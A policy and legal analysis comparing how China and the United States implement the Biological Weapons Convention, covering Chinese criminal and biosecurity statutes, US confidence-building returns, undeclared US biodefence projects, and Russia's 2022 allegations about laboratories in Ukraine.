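China acceded to the Convention on 15 November 1984, but for the next 17 years it had no criminal offence aimed at making or hoarding pathogens. According to *Chinese Biosafety Laws and Regulations* (Hu, Xiang and colleagues, 2014), before the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003 China had only scattered departmental rules on work with pathogens and no specific biosafety law. The paper, written by quarantine officials in Guangdong, describes the position in early 2007. By then the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued a regulation that sorts pathogens into four risk classes and laboratories into four containment levels. The regulation also made the health and agriculture ministries responsible for approving laboratories and their planned experiments.

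In August 2003, 83 member countries sent officials to Geneva to compare their implementing laws. China (2003) had submitted a four-page list of its laws and regulations the month before, and UNODA's index of the meeting's papers includes a second Chinese submission, on implementation and oversight. The *Statement on National Implementation Measures* (2003) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named the Criminal Law and the Customs Law but was almost entirely about exports. The criminal charges it mentioned were for exporting controlled biological items without a licence. The ministry also declared that China had never developed, produced or stockpiled biological weapons.

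The offences that apply inside China come from an amendment to the Criminal Law that was then less than two years old. *China's Non-proliferation and Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2025), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists six laws and regulations under the biological field but puts this amendment under "other relevant laws".

### What Criminal Law Amendment III punishes

The National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) dates from 1979, and the legislature rewrote it in 1997. The National People's Congress' *Third Amendment to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2001), usually called Amendment III, took effect on 29 December 2001, the day the legislature's Standing Committee adopted it. That was about two months after the USA PATRIOT Act. Its opening sentence gives the punishment of terrorism as the first aim and does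 not mention the Convention. The amendment revised six articles and added two. These are the ones that matter most for biological weapons:

| Article | Conduct | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | Spreading poisonous or radioactive substances, infectious-disease pathogens or "other substances" so as to endanger public security, without serious consequences | 3 to 10 years |
| 115 | The same, where it causes serious injury, death or heavy loss of property | 10 years to life, or death |
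| 125 | Illegally making, trading, transporting or storing such substances, endangering public security | 3 to 10 years; in serious cases 10 years to life, or death |
| 127 | Stealing or seizing such substances, endangering public security | 3 to 10 years; in serious cases, or for robbery, 10 years to life, or death |
| 120a (new) | Funding a terrorist organisation or a terrorist | Up to 5 years; 5 years or more in serious cases |
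| 291a (new) | Hoaxes involving such substances, and invented biochemical threats | Up to 5 years; 5 years or more if the consequences are serious |

The second paragraph of Article 125 carries the same penalties as the first, which covers guns, ammunition and explosives. Until 2001 the second paragraph covered only nuclear material. The drafters then extended it to poisons and pathogens, so a person who illegally stores plague bacteria faces the same range of sentences as one who illegally stores dynamite.

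Articles 114 to 127 are in the Criminal Law's chapter on crimes against public security, alongside arson and breaching dikes. These offenses belong there because the prosecution must prove that the defendant handled a dangerous substance illegally and that this endangered the public. It does not have to prove that the defendant wanted a weapon, and the amendment never uses the term "biological weapon". Under Section 175 of the U.S. Code, by contrast, guilt depends on whether the material was for use as a weapon or lacked a peaceful justification.

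China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the amendment a little too broadly. In its 2026 account of how China implements the Convention, the ministry says that "any" illegal manufacture, trade, transport, storage or release of these materials is a crime against public security. Under the amendment's text, the act must also endanger the public. Keeping a vial locked up where it endangers nobody may break a safety rule without amounting to this crime.

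Some conduct that the Convention bans is also hard to fit into these articles. They cover making or storing an agent but do not mention developing a weapon. They also do not cover sprayers or other delivery equipment, unless the device counts as ammunition or an explosive. The general part of the Criminal Law partly makes up for this by punishing preparation for a crime as well as attempts, so somebody who buys a fermenter to make anthrax for an attack is already liable. The US biological weapons statute had no equivalent until Congress added attempts and conspiracies in 1996.

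The UN Security Council's 1540 Committee, which tracks how countries keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups, faced the same gaps. Before the Biosecurity Law existed, the committee compiled a matrix of Chinese law, mostly from China's own reports. It listed articles 114, 115, 125 and 127 of the Criminal Law as the penalties for most acts involving biological weapons. For the underlying ban on developing, acquiring or possessing the weapons, it could cite only article 9 of the same law.

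Article 9 is a weak legal basis for that ban. It gives Chinese courts jurisdiction over crimes defined in treaties that China has joined, to the extent that the treaty obliges China to act. This works for treaties on hijacking or torture, which define a crime and require governments to prosecute it. The Biological Weapons Convention, however, prohibits certain actions by states and leaves each state to define the crimes in its own law. The committee cautions that its matrix does not measure compliance, so the entry is best read as a record of what China relied on at the time.

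### What the Biosecurity Law added

China's explicit domestic ban on biological weapons came with the Biosecurity Law, more than 36 years after it joined the treaty. According to *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* on the NPC Observer, a site that tracks the legislature, the law was adopted on 17 October 2020, took effect on 15 April 2021 and was amended on 26 April 2024. The legislature's environmental protection committee drafted it. According to *China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities* (Haynes, 2021), the bill was not originally a high priority but gained importance after a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. COVID-19 reportedly sped it up further.

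Those origins help explain why the law is so broad. Its 88 articles cover epidemics, invasive species, drug resistance, human genetic data and laboratory safety. Only five, in chapter VII, deal with bioterrorism and biological weapons.

Article 61 of the National People's Congress' *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) requires the state to take "all necessary measures" to prevent bioterrorism and biological weapons. It bans anyone from developing, manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, storing, possessing or using biological weapons, and from instigating, financing or assisting others to develop, manufacture or acquire them. The first ban follows Article I of the Convention and adds use, which the treaty's text leaves out. The second corresponds to Article III, under which governments promise not to help anyone else get the weapons.

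Article 85 defines biological weapons in nearly the Convention's own words. They are microbes, other biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes do not require, together with weapons, equipment and vehicles designed to deliver them. This definition includes the general purpose criterion, so a stock can be a biological weapon under Chinese law because it is larger than peaceful purposes require, whatever its owner intended. The English translation contains a stray "or" that, taken literally, would make every toxin a weapon, but the Chinese text does not have this error.

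Article 62 requires State Council departments to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that could be used for bioterrorism or to make biological weapons, and to supervise the listed items. Article 63 requires those departments, together with "relevant military organs", to monitor and investigate the import, export, acquisition, manufacture, transfer and release of such items. It does not assign any of these tasks to a particular ministry. The ordinary inspection powers are in article 25, which lets inspectors enter premises, copy records, seal sites and seize equipment. This wording comes from another translation of the statute, the National People's Congress' *Biosafety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024).

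Articles 64 and 65 cover the aftermath of an attack and weapons left over from past wars. Leftover weapons have a particular history in China, where Japan's Unit 731 ran a biological weapons programme before and during the Second World War.

A computer model that designs toxins would not be a biological weapon under article 85, which, like the American definitions, covers physical agents and equipment. But Chinese officials have more legal options than American prosecutors do. They could list a design tool as "technology" under article 62. They could also rely on article 34, which prohibits biotechnology research that may threaten public health. The law's definition of biotechnology research includes modifying and synthesising organisms by scientific and engineering methods. A slightly broader reading would cover computational design, though ministries may not have read it that way.

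### From a breach of article 61 to a criminal charge

The liability chapter of the Biosecurity Law (articles 72 to 84) sets no penalty for violating article 61, which bans biological weapons. Article 77 sets a fine of at least 200,000 yuan for a researcher who releases used laboratory animals onto the market, but the chapter sets no fine for building a biological weapon.

Article 74 sets the closest administrative penalties, for prohibited biotechnology research. Officials can stop the work, confiscate the materials and fine the offender between 1 million and 10 million yuan, or ten to twenty times the illegal gains if those gains are 1 million yuan or more. The people in charge can each be fined up to 200,000 yuan and banned from working in the field for ten years or for life. Article 78 sets smaller fines for buying listed equipment or biological material without registering the purchase,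 and for individuals who hold such items privately.

Criminal punishment depends on article 82, which makes anyone whose violation "constitutes a crime" criminally liable. That article creates no offence of its own. Chinese courts can convict only where a law expressly makes the act a crime, and in practice this means finding a matching article in the Criminal Law. A prosecutor would go through roughly these steps:

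1. Establish that the material is a biological weapon under article 85 and that the defendant did one of the things article 61 bans.
2. Choose an article of the Criminal Law that fits the conduct, such as 125 for making or storing, 127 for theft, or 114 and 115 for release.
3. Prove every element of that offence, including danger to the public.

The first step may make the prosecution easier, though it is not strictly necessary, since article 125 existed for two decades before article 61. Article 125 applies only to someone who stores a substance "illegally", and a scientist with a permit could argue that her storage was legal. Since 2021, a prosecutor has been able to answer that no permit covers a quantity that article 61 prohibits. This reading of how the two laws fit together is plausible but not established.

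The legislature could have written a dedicated offence into Amendment XI to the Criminal Law, which took effect on 1 March 2021, six weeks before the Biosecurity Law, and contains several provisions that support that law. The best-known example, described in *Towards Better Governance on Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2022), a study led from Tianjin University, is a new offence of implanting a gene-edited or cloned embryo. In 2019 a Shenzhen court had convicted He Jiankui, the scientist behind the gene-edited babies, of practising medicine without a licence, because no closer offence existed. The amendment also widened the offence of obstructing the control of infectious diseases, which according to China Justice Observer could not previously cover COVID-19, and added offences on human genetic resources and invasive species.

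It added nothing for article 61. The drafters probably thought that the articles on dangerous substances were enough. Those articles are enough for a terrorist who has anthrax, but they fit less well when someone has worked on a weapon without yet producing anything that endangers the public.

### Which institutions are responsible

The Foreign Ministry is China's national contact point for the Convention. The ministry belongs to an inter-agency group with the ministries of defence, public security, commerce, agriculture, and science and technology, as well as the National Health Commission, the customs administration and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The ministry's 2026 account describes each agency's responsibilities as clear but does not list them.

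The Biosecurity Law set up another structure with a broader scope. Under articles 10 and 11 of the National People's Congress's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024), the central leadership body for national security decides biosecurity policy. A national coordination mechanism, with its own office and expert committee, oversees the work. Its members include the departments for health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs, and a military body that the law does not name. Provinces have their own coordination mechanisms.

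The two lists of members overlap considerably, and the Foreign Ministry does not explain how the bodies relate to each other. The Asia Centre for Health Security's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026), by a fellow based in China, also lists the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, as a lead institution, but it is not on the Foreign Ministry's list. Foreign officials can send questions about Chinese implementation to the Foreign Ministry, but the agencies that would know the answers are elsewhere in the government.

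### What the law provides for the armed forces

Article 61 has no exception for soldiers or officials. But Article 87 leaves the biosecurity activities of the People's Liberation Army and the People's Armed Police to separate rules made by the Central Military Commission, the body that commands them. Those rules must follow the principles of the Biosecurity Law. On a natural reading, the commission may decide how military laboratories operate but may not authorise them to make biological weapons.

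Outsiders cannot easily check whether the military rules respect that limit. The Foreign Ministry's 2025 catalogue of relevant laws lists no biosecurity rules from the Central Military Commission, and article 86 of the Biosecurity Law places biosecurity information that is a national secret under the secrecy laws. Civilian inspectors have no express power over military sites. The armed forces do, however, help police civilian activity, because article 63 gives military organs a role in monitoring suspicious materials.

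Pearson and Sims (2003), in *Preparing for the First Meeting of the States Parties*, point to a little-used part of the confidence-building measure on legislation. Since April 1992, members have agreed to be prepared to send copies of their laws and regulations, or written details of other measures, to any member that requests them. The United States could ask China for the military rules under this commitment, and China could ask for the Pentagon's compliance procedures, although the main American directive is already public. The commitment is only politically binding, and a government could refuse to hand over anything it classed as secret.

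### The complaint that the law is vague

In *Assessing China's New Biosafety Law*, Huang, then a doctoral student in biodefence, compares the law to an American strategy document, which sets out broad principles and leaves ministries to supply the details. Her most relevant objection is that the law does not identify the criminal provisions that apply to violations, or indicate whether China would create new ones. She also notes that article 62 gives no criteria for its lists. Haynes largely agrees, and adds that different bodies impose the various sanctions, with no central oversight. He cites Huang's commentary several times, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

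The law allows officials to confiscate equipment, revoke licences and ban people from research for life, so Huang goes too far when she writes that it provides for no penalties other than fines. Its definition of a biological weapon is also no vaguer than the treaty's. The objection about criminal provisions is harder to answer, because article 82 doesn't name the relevant articles, though it could have done so in a single line.

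The Chinese lawyers Zhou and Wang, in *Biosafety Law*, told clients that classification criteria and lists for high-, medium- and low-risk research would be issued after the law. Chinese legislation often begins with a general statute, and ministries add rules afterwards. As the law took effect, Cao (2021), in *Govt vows tougher implementation of Biosecurity Law*, reported that the authorities had pledged measures to implement it better. The Tianjin-led study defended the law for bringing together scattered older measures, many of which had been hard to enforce because they carried no real punishment. It also conceded that China has trouble balancing specific rules against overly general ones.

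Five years on, some details are still missing. The Foreign Ministry's catalogue includes export control lists and rules on storing animal pathogens, but no list identified as made under article 62. Officials may consider the existing lists sufficient. The Asia Centre for Health Security generally praises China's progress but still finds gaps between regulators' responsibilities and in areas where science has advanced faster than oversight.

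### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The April 2024 amendment changed the ban little, and Chapter VII kept its position and title. The legislature passed the amendment together with changes to laws on farm technology and the protection of minors, after a reorganisation of ministries moved oversight of human genetic resources from the science ministry to the health authorities.

China's new export control rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, took effect in December 2024. In 2025 the legislature revised the infectious diseases law and passed a new law on public health emergencies, but both laws concern outbreaks rather than weapons. The Foreign Ministry's account of how China implements the convention, updated in May 2026, still relies on Amendment III and the Biosecurity Law, and the newest measures it names are the December 2024 export rules. Like the United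 States, China has changed related regulations but not its criminal provisions on biological weapons.

### The toxicologist's freezer under Chinese law

Suppose the toxicologist with 10 grams of ricin, enough to supply her project for 500 years, works in Shanghai instead. In the United States, she probably would not be convicted of holding a weapon, but she could face up to ten years in prison for holding an unjustified quantity.

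If no peaceful purpose requires 10 grams, the surplus meets the definition of a biological weapon in article 85 of the Biosecurity Law, and article 61 forbids her to store or possess it, even if her intentions are good. She could still argue, like her American counterpart, that her work justifies the amount.

The breach alone would not send her to prison. A prosecutor would have to charge her under article 125 of the Criminal Law with illegally storing a poisonous substance and endangering public security. Ricin is also a controlled chemical in China because the Chemical Weapons Convention covers it, so storing more than her approvals allow would probably be illegal on that ground too. The two sides would then argue over whether she had endangered public security. Her lawyer would point to a locked freezer in a supervised laboratory, and the prosecutor to the harm 10 grams could do if somebody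 stole it.

Chinese courts sometimes infer danger from the weight of a substance. In 2003 the Supreme People's Court set a threshold of 50 grams for illegally making, trading, transporting or storing certain banned rat poisons. Ricin is not one of them, so the threshold is only a rough analogy, but her amount is below it.

If the court convicted her, the normal minimum sentence would be three years, whereas section 175(b) sets a maximum but no minimum. It seems more likely that officials would instead confiscate the ricin, order the laboratory to correct its records and perhaps impose a fine. An email offering to sell some of the ricin to a poisoner would make the case much more serious, as it would in the United States. Article 125 covers illegal trading, and she could also be an accomplice to whatever the buyer planned.

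Chinese law is clear about whether the Chinese researcher may keep the ricin but much less clear about what happens if she does, so the outcome is harder to predict than it is for her American counterpart. If her laboratory belonged to the army, rules made by the Central Military Commission would apply, and an outside lawyer might not be able to look them up.

### The two systems side by side

Pearson and Sims's checklist for an implementing law includes bans, penalties, search powers, liability for companies, application abroad and changes to military law so that the ban covers the armed forces "without exception". Both countries' laws satisfy most of it. China's ban is closer to the treaty's wording and expressly covers both the use of biological weapons and help to anyone, but its penalties come from offences that the legislature wrote for a different purpose. The American statute puts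 the ban and the punishment in the same section, which makes it easier for a foreign government to see what is illegal and how it is punished.

Neither country's law covers every offence committed abroad. China's general rules cover its own citizens anywhere, and foreigners who commit serious crimes against China or its citizens, if the act is also a crime where it took place. In *On International Prosecution of Biological Weapons Crimes* (2024), Li, a criminal law scholar at Hebei University, proposes a treaty modelled on the Convention against Torture that would let any country prosecute individuals for biological weapons crimes. Li argues that China would have to improve the Biosecurity Law and the Criminal Law so that they apply abroad, which suggests that article 9 does not already give them that scope.

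The two countries' published enforcement records differ more than their laws do. American courts have explained in detail how they decide whether a jar of ricin is a weapon. China's Foreign Ministry says the country has "strictly enforced" its laws but cites no prosecution. There may have been few suitable cases, or prosecutors may have treated them as ordinary poisonings. Either way, other governments have no decided case that tests how articles 61 and 125 work together.

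| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the ban | 1989 Act, now section 175 of title 18 | Article 61 of the Biosecurity Law, with penalties from the Criminal Law as amended in 2001 |
| Definition of the weapon | Agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon"; separate offence for an unjustified type or quantity | Agent or toxin of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose requires, or equipment designed to deliver it |
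| Mental state | Knowledge, plus a weapons purpose for the main offence | None stated in article 61; article 125 requires intentional conduct but no weapons purpose |
| Penalties | Up to life for a weapon; up to 10 years for an unjustified type or quantity | No penalty specific to article 61; under article 125, 3 years to life, or death |
| Reach abroad | Offences by or against Americans | Offences by Chinese citizens; serious offences by foreigners against China or its citizens, with conditions |
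| State and military bodies | No exemption in section 175, but its application to the government is unsettled; internal compliance reviews | No exemption in article 61; the Central Military Commission makes separate rules for the armed forces |
| Published enforcement record | Several reported cases, mostly about ricin | No prosecution cited in the Foreign Ministry's accounts of implementation |

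## What the United States discloses in its annual reports

### How the government compiles its return

The State Department compiles the American return over about four months. A department poster from the early 2010s sets out the calendar. In early December the department requests data from federal agencies, universities and private institutions, which collect it until February. The department assembles a draft in early March, the agencies check the whole draft later that month, and the department sends it to Geneva in early April, shortly before the 15 April deadline. The department's *Confidence-Building Measure Return Covering 2014* (2015) is dated 15 April.

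Nine federal bodies contribute to the annual report: the departments of State, Defense, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services, plus the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency. People who know the work first-hand, such as heads of laboratories, enter the data. An official in each agency approves it, and the State Department approves the final version. The agencies have used a shared online system for this since the report covering 2010. Before that, staff emailed Word documents and spent much of their time fixing typing errors and inconsistent terms.

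These checks can catch a missing page, but not a problem that the laboratory itself is unaware of. In May 2015, six weeks after the date on that return, the Pentagon disclosed that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been shipping live anthrax spores for about a decade, believing they were dead. The spores reached nearly 200 laboratories, including one at an American air base in South Korea. The State Department had no way of knowing the spores were live when Dugway itself did not. The CBM forms don't cover shipments, so Dugway's mistake did not make the return wrong.

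### Public since 2010, with a restricted version as well

The State Department says the United States has consistently submitted annual reports, and its poster dates the practice from 1986. That date must be slightly too early, because the BWC Implementation Support Unit gives October 1987 as the deadline for the first exchange of reports.

For more than two decades, only other governments could read the American returns. In December 2009 Ellen Tauscher, then an under secretary of state, told the treaty's annual meeting in Geneva that the United States would start publishing them, and it did so in 2010. Few countries published theirs at the time; SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counted 70 returns by mid-November 2010, of which 18 were public. UNODA's web page *CBM Report Submissions* (2026) lists the countries that have reported and links to the returns they have agreed to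 publish.

The United States does not necessarily publish everything it sends. In 2023 it filed both a public and a restricted return, which Shearer and colleagues mention in a footnote without describing how the two differed. The restricted return might add only a few names and telephone numbers, or it might describe whole projects, and outsiders can't tell which. Chinese and Russian officials can read both versions, so a project missing from the public return has not necessarily been hidden from other governments.

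American officials have not claimed that the returns prove anything about compliance. In a working paper for the current Geneva talks, the United States wrote that CBMs promote transparency but "do not constitute verification". In an earlier paper, the United States (2012) wrote that even universal reporting would be a "hollow, ceremonial accomplishment" unless governments also made the data more useful and read it.

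### The high-containment laboratories

The staff numbers, floor areas and budgets in the American annual report change every year, and the report is the only official source for them. But readers can tell from public facts about American laboratories and spending what each form has to cover and which answers need careful reading.

Part 1 of Form A, on maximum-containment laboratories, is the simplest case. These were the main American sites built to that standard at the start of 2025:

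| Laboratory | Place | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases | Fort Detrick, Maryland | Army |
| National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center | Fort Detrick, Maryland | Department of Homeland Security, through a contractor |
| Integrated Research Facility | Fort Detrick, Maryland | National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
| Rocky Mountain Laboratories | Hamilton, Montana | NIH |
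| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Atlanta, Georgia | Department of Health and Human Services |
| National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility | Manhattan, Kansas | Department of Agriculture |
| Galveston National Laboratory | Galveston, Texas | University of Texas Medical Branch |
| National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories | Boston, Massachusetts | Boston University |
| Georgia State University | Atlanta, Georgia | The university |
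| Texas Biomedical Research Institute | San Antonio, Texas | Private non-profit institute |

None of these laboratories is secret, and most have their own websites. A foreign government learns more from the details the form requires about each one, such as the size of the containment units and whether the defence ministry pays for any of the work. It could also compare returns and ask why a laboratory had doubled its containment space in two years, or why the Army had begun paying for work at a civilian university.

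Three of the ten sites are at Fort Detrick, an Army base that was the centre of the old American biological weapons programme. That history explains some of the foreign suspicion of the base, and it is a good reason for the United States to describe the work there in detail.

### Biodefence money and the contractors who spend it

Part 2 of Form A takes more judgement, because American biodefence is spread across military and civilian agencies that define it differently. The Pentagon's Chemical and Biological Defense Program costs more than a billion dollars a year, but that includes gas masks and nerve agent antidotes as well as vaccines. The NIH classed about $2 billion a year of its research as biodefence in the late 2010s. Much of that money went on diseases such as Ebola and influenza, which would need study even if nobody had considered using them as weapons. Depending on what they count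 as biodefence, officials could honestly report totals that differ by billions of dollars. A sudden jump in the figure may mean that the government has started a large project, or only that it has reclassified an existing one.

The form also requires states to report the share of the money that goes to contractors and other outside institutions. That share matters a great deal for the United States, because the NIH passes more than four fifths of its whole budget to universities, hospitals and companies. The Pentagon and the Department of Energy also have biodefence work done at national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which contractors operate for the government.

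A government has to describe a facility separately only if a "substantial proportion" of the facility's resources goes to the biodefence programme. The Army's institute at Fort Detrick meets that test. A university department with one Pentagon grant among forty others probably doesn't, and neither does a software company that models proteins for several customers. The return can therefore be complete under the rules without naming many of the people doing the research, whose work would appear only as part of a percentage.

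### The remaining forms

Form B covers unusual outbreaks, such as the spread of H5N1 bird flu among dairy cattle, which federal scientists confirmed in March 2024. The virus was not known to infect cattle in this way. Other governments would have learned of the outbreak from the news a year before the report was due. The form is more useful for a small outbreak near a military laboratory, about which there might be little public information.

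In Form C, the United States reports its basic policy on scientific publication, a 1985 presidential directive. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify any result it needs to control for national security. The directive does not cover research that is already classified, which attracts most of the suspicion about biodefence.

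Form E has to cover the offences in title 18, export controls and the rules on select agents. It is the easiest part of the US report to check because the laws are public and courts have explained several of them.

Form F covers past programmes, but only from 1 January 1946, so it leaves out part of the American history. According to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*, the Army's Chemical Warfare Service studied ricin after the First World War and explored sticking it to bullets and spreading it as an aerosol. The United States built a full programme in the early 1940s because its intelligence agencies wrongly believed that Germany had one. The programme combined offensive and defensive work from the start, which Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, argued was necessary for a strong defence.

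The US biological weapons programme achieved more after 1946 than before. Scientists at Fort Detrick developed agents, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas produced them, and crews tested them at Dugway and elsewhere. By the time Nixon ended the programme in 1969, the United States had turned anthrax, tularemia and several other diseases into weapons, along with crop diseases. It destroyed the stocks between 1971 and 1973. Admitting to this does the United States little harm, since historians have described it at length.

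Form G covers vaccine plants, such as Merck's at West Point and Sanofi's at Swiftwater, both in Pennsylvania, and Emergent BioSolutions' anthrax vaccine plant in Lansing, Michigan. The Food and Drug Administration licenses these vaccines and publishes the manufacturers' names, so Form G mainly saves foreign officials time in finding this information.

### Artificial intelligence in the programme and in the returns

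The forms contain no question about artificial intelligence, machine learning or computational design. The United States can report such work only in the free text of Form A, part 2, where each agency describes its aims and main lines of research, or in each major facility's list of recent papers.

The United States has relevant AI work to report. The Biological Technologies Office at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, recently invited proposals under a broad multi-year call. According to Defence Blog's *Pentagon seeks AI-driven bio solutions to protect troops*, a central theme is building AI and machine learning into biological research and military systems. The office wants technology that helps detect threats and protect troops, which comes close to a definition of biodefence.

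A more specific case is GUIDE, a Pentagon-funded programme in which the Lawrence Livermore laboratory uses machine learning and simulation to design antibodies. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, the scientists described their work on a Covid antibody that had stopped working well against the Omicron variant. They used a computer to search a space of more than 10<sup>17</sup> possible redesigns and chose 376 for laboratory tests. Some of those restored the antibody's potency.

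GUIDE could appear in three places in a return: the Pentagon's account of its aims and spending, the description of Livermore if the laboratory counts as a major facility, and the list of papers. The paper's title alone would show that Livermore had redesigned an antibody by computer, but not what the model could do with a toxin, who else had access to it, or whether anyone had tested it for misuse.

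It is unclear how often the American returns mention such work, or when they first did. Shearer and colleagues did not search the returns for technical terms. The United States has published its returns since 2010, so someone could search the public versions, but counting the phrase "artificial intelligence" would not be enough. Scientists in 2010 were more likely to write "bioinformatics", "computational modelling" or "in silico" for work that a grant officer would now call AI, so a rise in the newer term could reflect a change in wording as much as a change in research. A programme description that named a model, its purpose and the laboratory that used it would be better evidence.

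### The projects that the *New York Times* revealed in 2001

The best reason to doubt that an American return is complete is that earlier ones were not. On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* described three secret projects, none of which the United States had declared in its annual returns:

- The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, the project that split government lawyers over what the Convention allows.
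- The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, had built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy. It wanted to know whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. The factory produced harmless relatives of anthrax.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a genetically altered strain of anthrax. Russian scientists had reported in 1997 that such a strain could overcome their own vaccine, and the Pentagon wanted to know whether it would overcome the American one.

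The Bush administration replied that all the work was defensive and consistent with the treaty. This is plausible, because nobody has produced evidence that the United States meant to use any of it as a weapon, and each project addressed a real question about what an enemy could do.

But the Convention's members created the CBMs to cover lawful research like this, which looks alarming if another country discovers it. If American intelligence had found an undeclared anthrax factory in the Iranian desert, few officials in Washington would have accepted that it was there to study what terrorists buy.

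The government had an argument under the rules for not reporting the Nevada factory as a facility, since the factory was small and the form covers only places that devote a substantial share of their resources to biodefence. That argument doesn't apply to the programme summary, where governments are supposed to describe their main lines of research, including work on how pathogens cause disease and how they spread through the air. Officials could still have argued that three small projects were not "principal" activities. Under a rule that depends on what a government considers important, governments will tend to leave out small secret projects, which are the ones most likely to worry other countries.

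The more candid defence was that the projects had to stay secret, because if the United States described a test of the anthrax vaccine against a resistant strain, an enemy would learn which strain to try. Administration officials told the *Times* that the need to protect such projects was a significant reason for rejecting the draft verification protocol earlier that year. The United States had a conflict of interest in the protocol talks that other delegations didn't know about. Leaving the projects off a CBM form broke only a political commitment, but under the protocol it might have had to either declare them or break a binding agreement.

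American reporting has improved since then. More agencies now take part, and the public can read at least one version of the returns. If the returns had been public in the 1990s, journalists could have compared them with what their sources were saying, and an official tempted to omit something would have had to consider that a journalist might notice.

The FBI is nevertheless the only intelligence agency named on the State Department's list of contributors. The Pentagon's entry should cover the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, so the agencies behind the factory and the altered anthrax can contribute to the return through it. The CIA, which built the bomblet, is not listed. It may supply information in some other way, but the published procedure doesn't mention one.

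Some biodefence work at publicly known laboratories has also stayed secret. The Department of Homeland Security's centre at Fort Detrick studies how attackers might use pathogens, and in 2004 one of its officials listed growing, modifying, packaging and dispersing agents among its tasks in a presentation. Arms control specialists objected that another country would struggle to distinguish this work from the early stages of a weapons programme. A return can give such a centre's address, budget and headcount without showing whether its work is defensive.

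Independent researchers provide a partial check. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *BioWeapons Monitor 2014* covers relevant activities in 19 countries, including the United States and China, in chapters written by local researchers from open sources and questions to governments, institutes and companies. Such research can find a published paper or a contract that an annual report has missed. It is unlikely to find a classified project. In 2001, reporters needed sources inside the government to do that.

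The US State Department (2025) also assesses American compliance in the annual report where it judges other countries. Readers can hold the government to this official statement, but the government is assessing its own compliance.

### American-supported laboratories abroad

Russia and China make a different complaint, about laboratories outside the United States. They object to the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which the United States set up in response to the collapse of the Soviet Union. The National Academies' *A Strategic Vision for Biological Threat Reduction* (2020) recounts that the collapse left weapons laboratories exposed and highly experienced scientists open to recruitment by hostile states or terrorists. Under the programme, American and former Soviet scientists worked together. The programme later paid for safer laboratories and better disease surveillance in several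 countries.

The Pentagon signed an agreement with Ukraine's health ministry in 2005. In June 2022, it said it had spent about $200 million in Ukraine and supported 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites there. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russian officials alleged that these sites were part of an American biological weapons programme. In March, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian told reporters that the United States controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries, 26 of them in Ukraine, and called on Washington to open them to scrutiny.

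The United States says the laboratories belong to the countries they are in, which run them for public health. It has helped to pay for equipment, training and repairs. On this view, China's figure counts places that received American help and wrongly describes them as under American control. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in March 2022 that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but had no mandate to investigate.

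Control also determines which country should report a laboratory. The biodefence form covers work on a country's territory or "under its jurisdiction or control anywhere". Ukraine should therefore declare a Ukrainian public health laboratory that has an American-supplied freezer, if the laboratory meets the threshold for declaration. The United States would have to declare it only if it controlled the work there. But the American armed forces do run their own medical research laboratories in countries such as Thailand, Kenya and Peru. These study malaria, dengue and other infections that soldiers catch, so the United States could say that they are not biodefence facilities. That argument will not satisfy a suspicious government, because they are still American military laboratories working on dangerous microbes overseas.

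Until it was abolished, Form D, which covered contacts between scientists, was a more suitable place to report the cooperative projects. An entry there would have left a dated record of what the two governments had told other members about the work before the dispute began, though it would not have persuaded Russia in 2022.

### The consultative meeting of 2022

At the end of June 2022, Russia asked for a formal consultative meeting under Article V. Members had held only one before, in 1997, after Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft. That meeting ended without a firm conclusion.

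The second formal consultative meeting opened in Geneva on 26 August 2022 and continued from 5 to 9 September, with 89 states parties taking part. Russia asked the United States and Ukraine what the laboratories were for, which pathogens they kept and what part the Pentagon played in funding them. Some of its evidence was genuine documents with innocent explanations, such as contracts for disease surveillance. It also cited an American patent for a drone that could release infected mosquitoes, but a patent doesn't show that anyone has built the invention or that a government has ordered it.

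American and Ukrainian officials responded with presentations on the programme. Homeland Security Today's *U.S. Refutes Russia's Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine* reproduces a State Department statement in which the United States said it had taken part "fully, transparently, and with integrity". The United States also accused the Russian delegation of giving selected countries a draft joint statement, with conclusions already in it, before the Americans and Ukrainians began to speak.

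The meeting ended without consensus on the substance. Russia maintained that the United States had not answered its questions, while the United States and its allies maintained that it had and that the allegations were baseless. Because the meeting worked by consensus, Russia could have blocked a formal rejection of its claims, however weak they were, and the United States could have blocked a finding that upheld them. The lack of a finding is therefore poor evidence for either side. Better evidence against the allegations is that Russia had months to present its case and physically controlled some Ukrainian territory, yet produced nothing that showed a weapon or a plan to make one.

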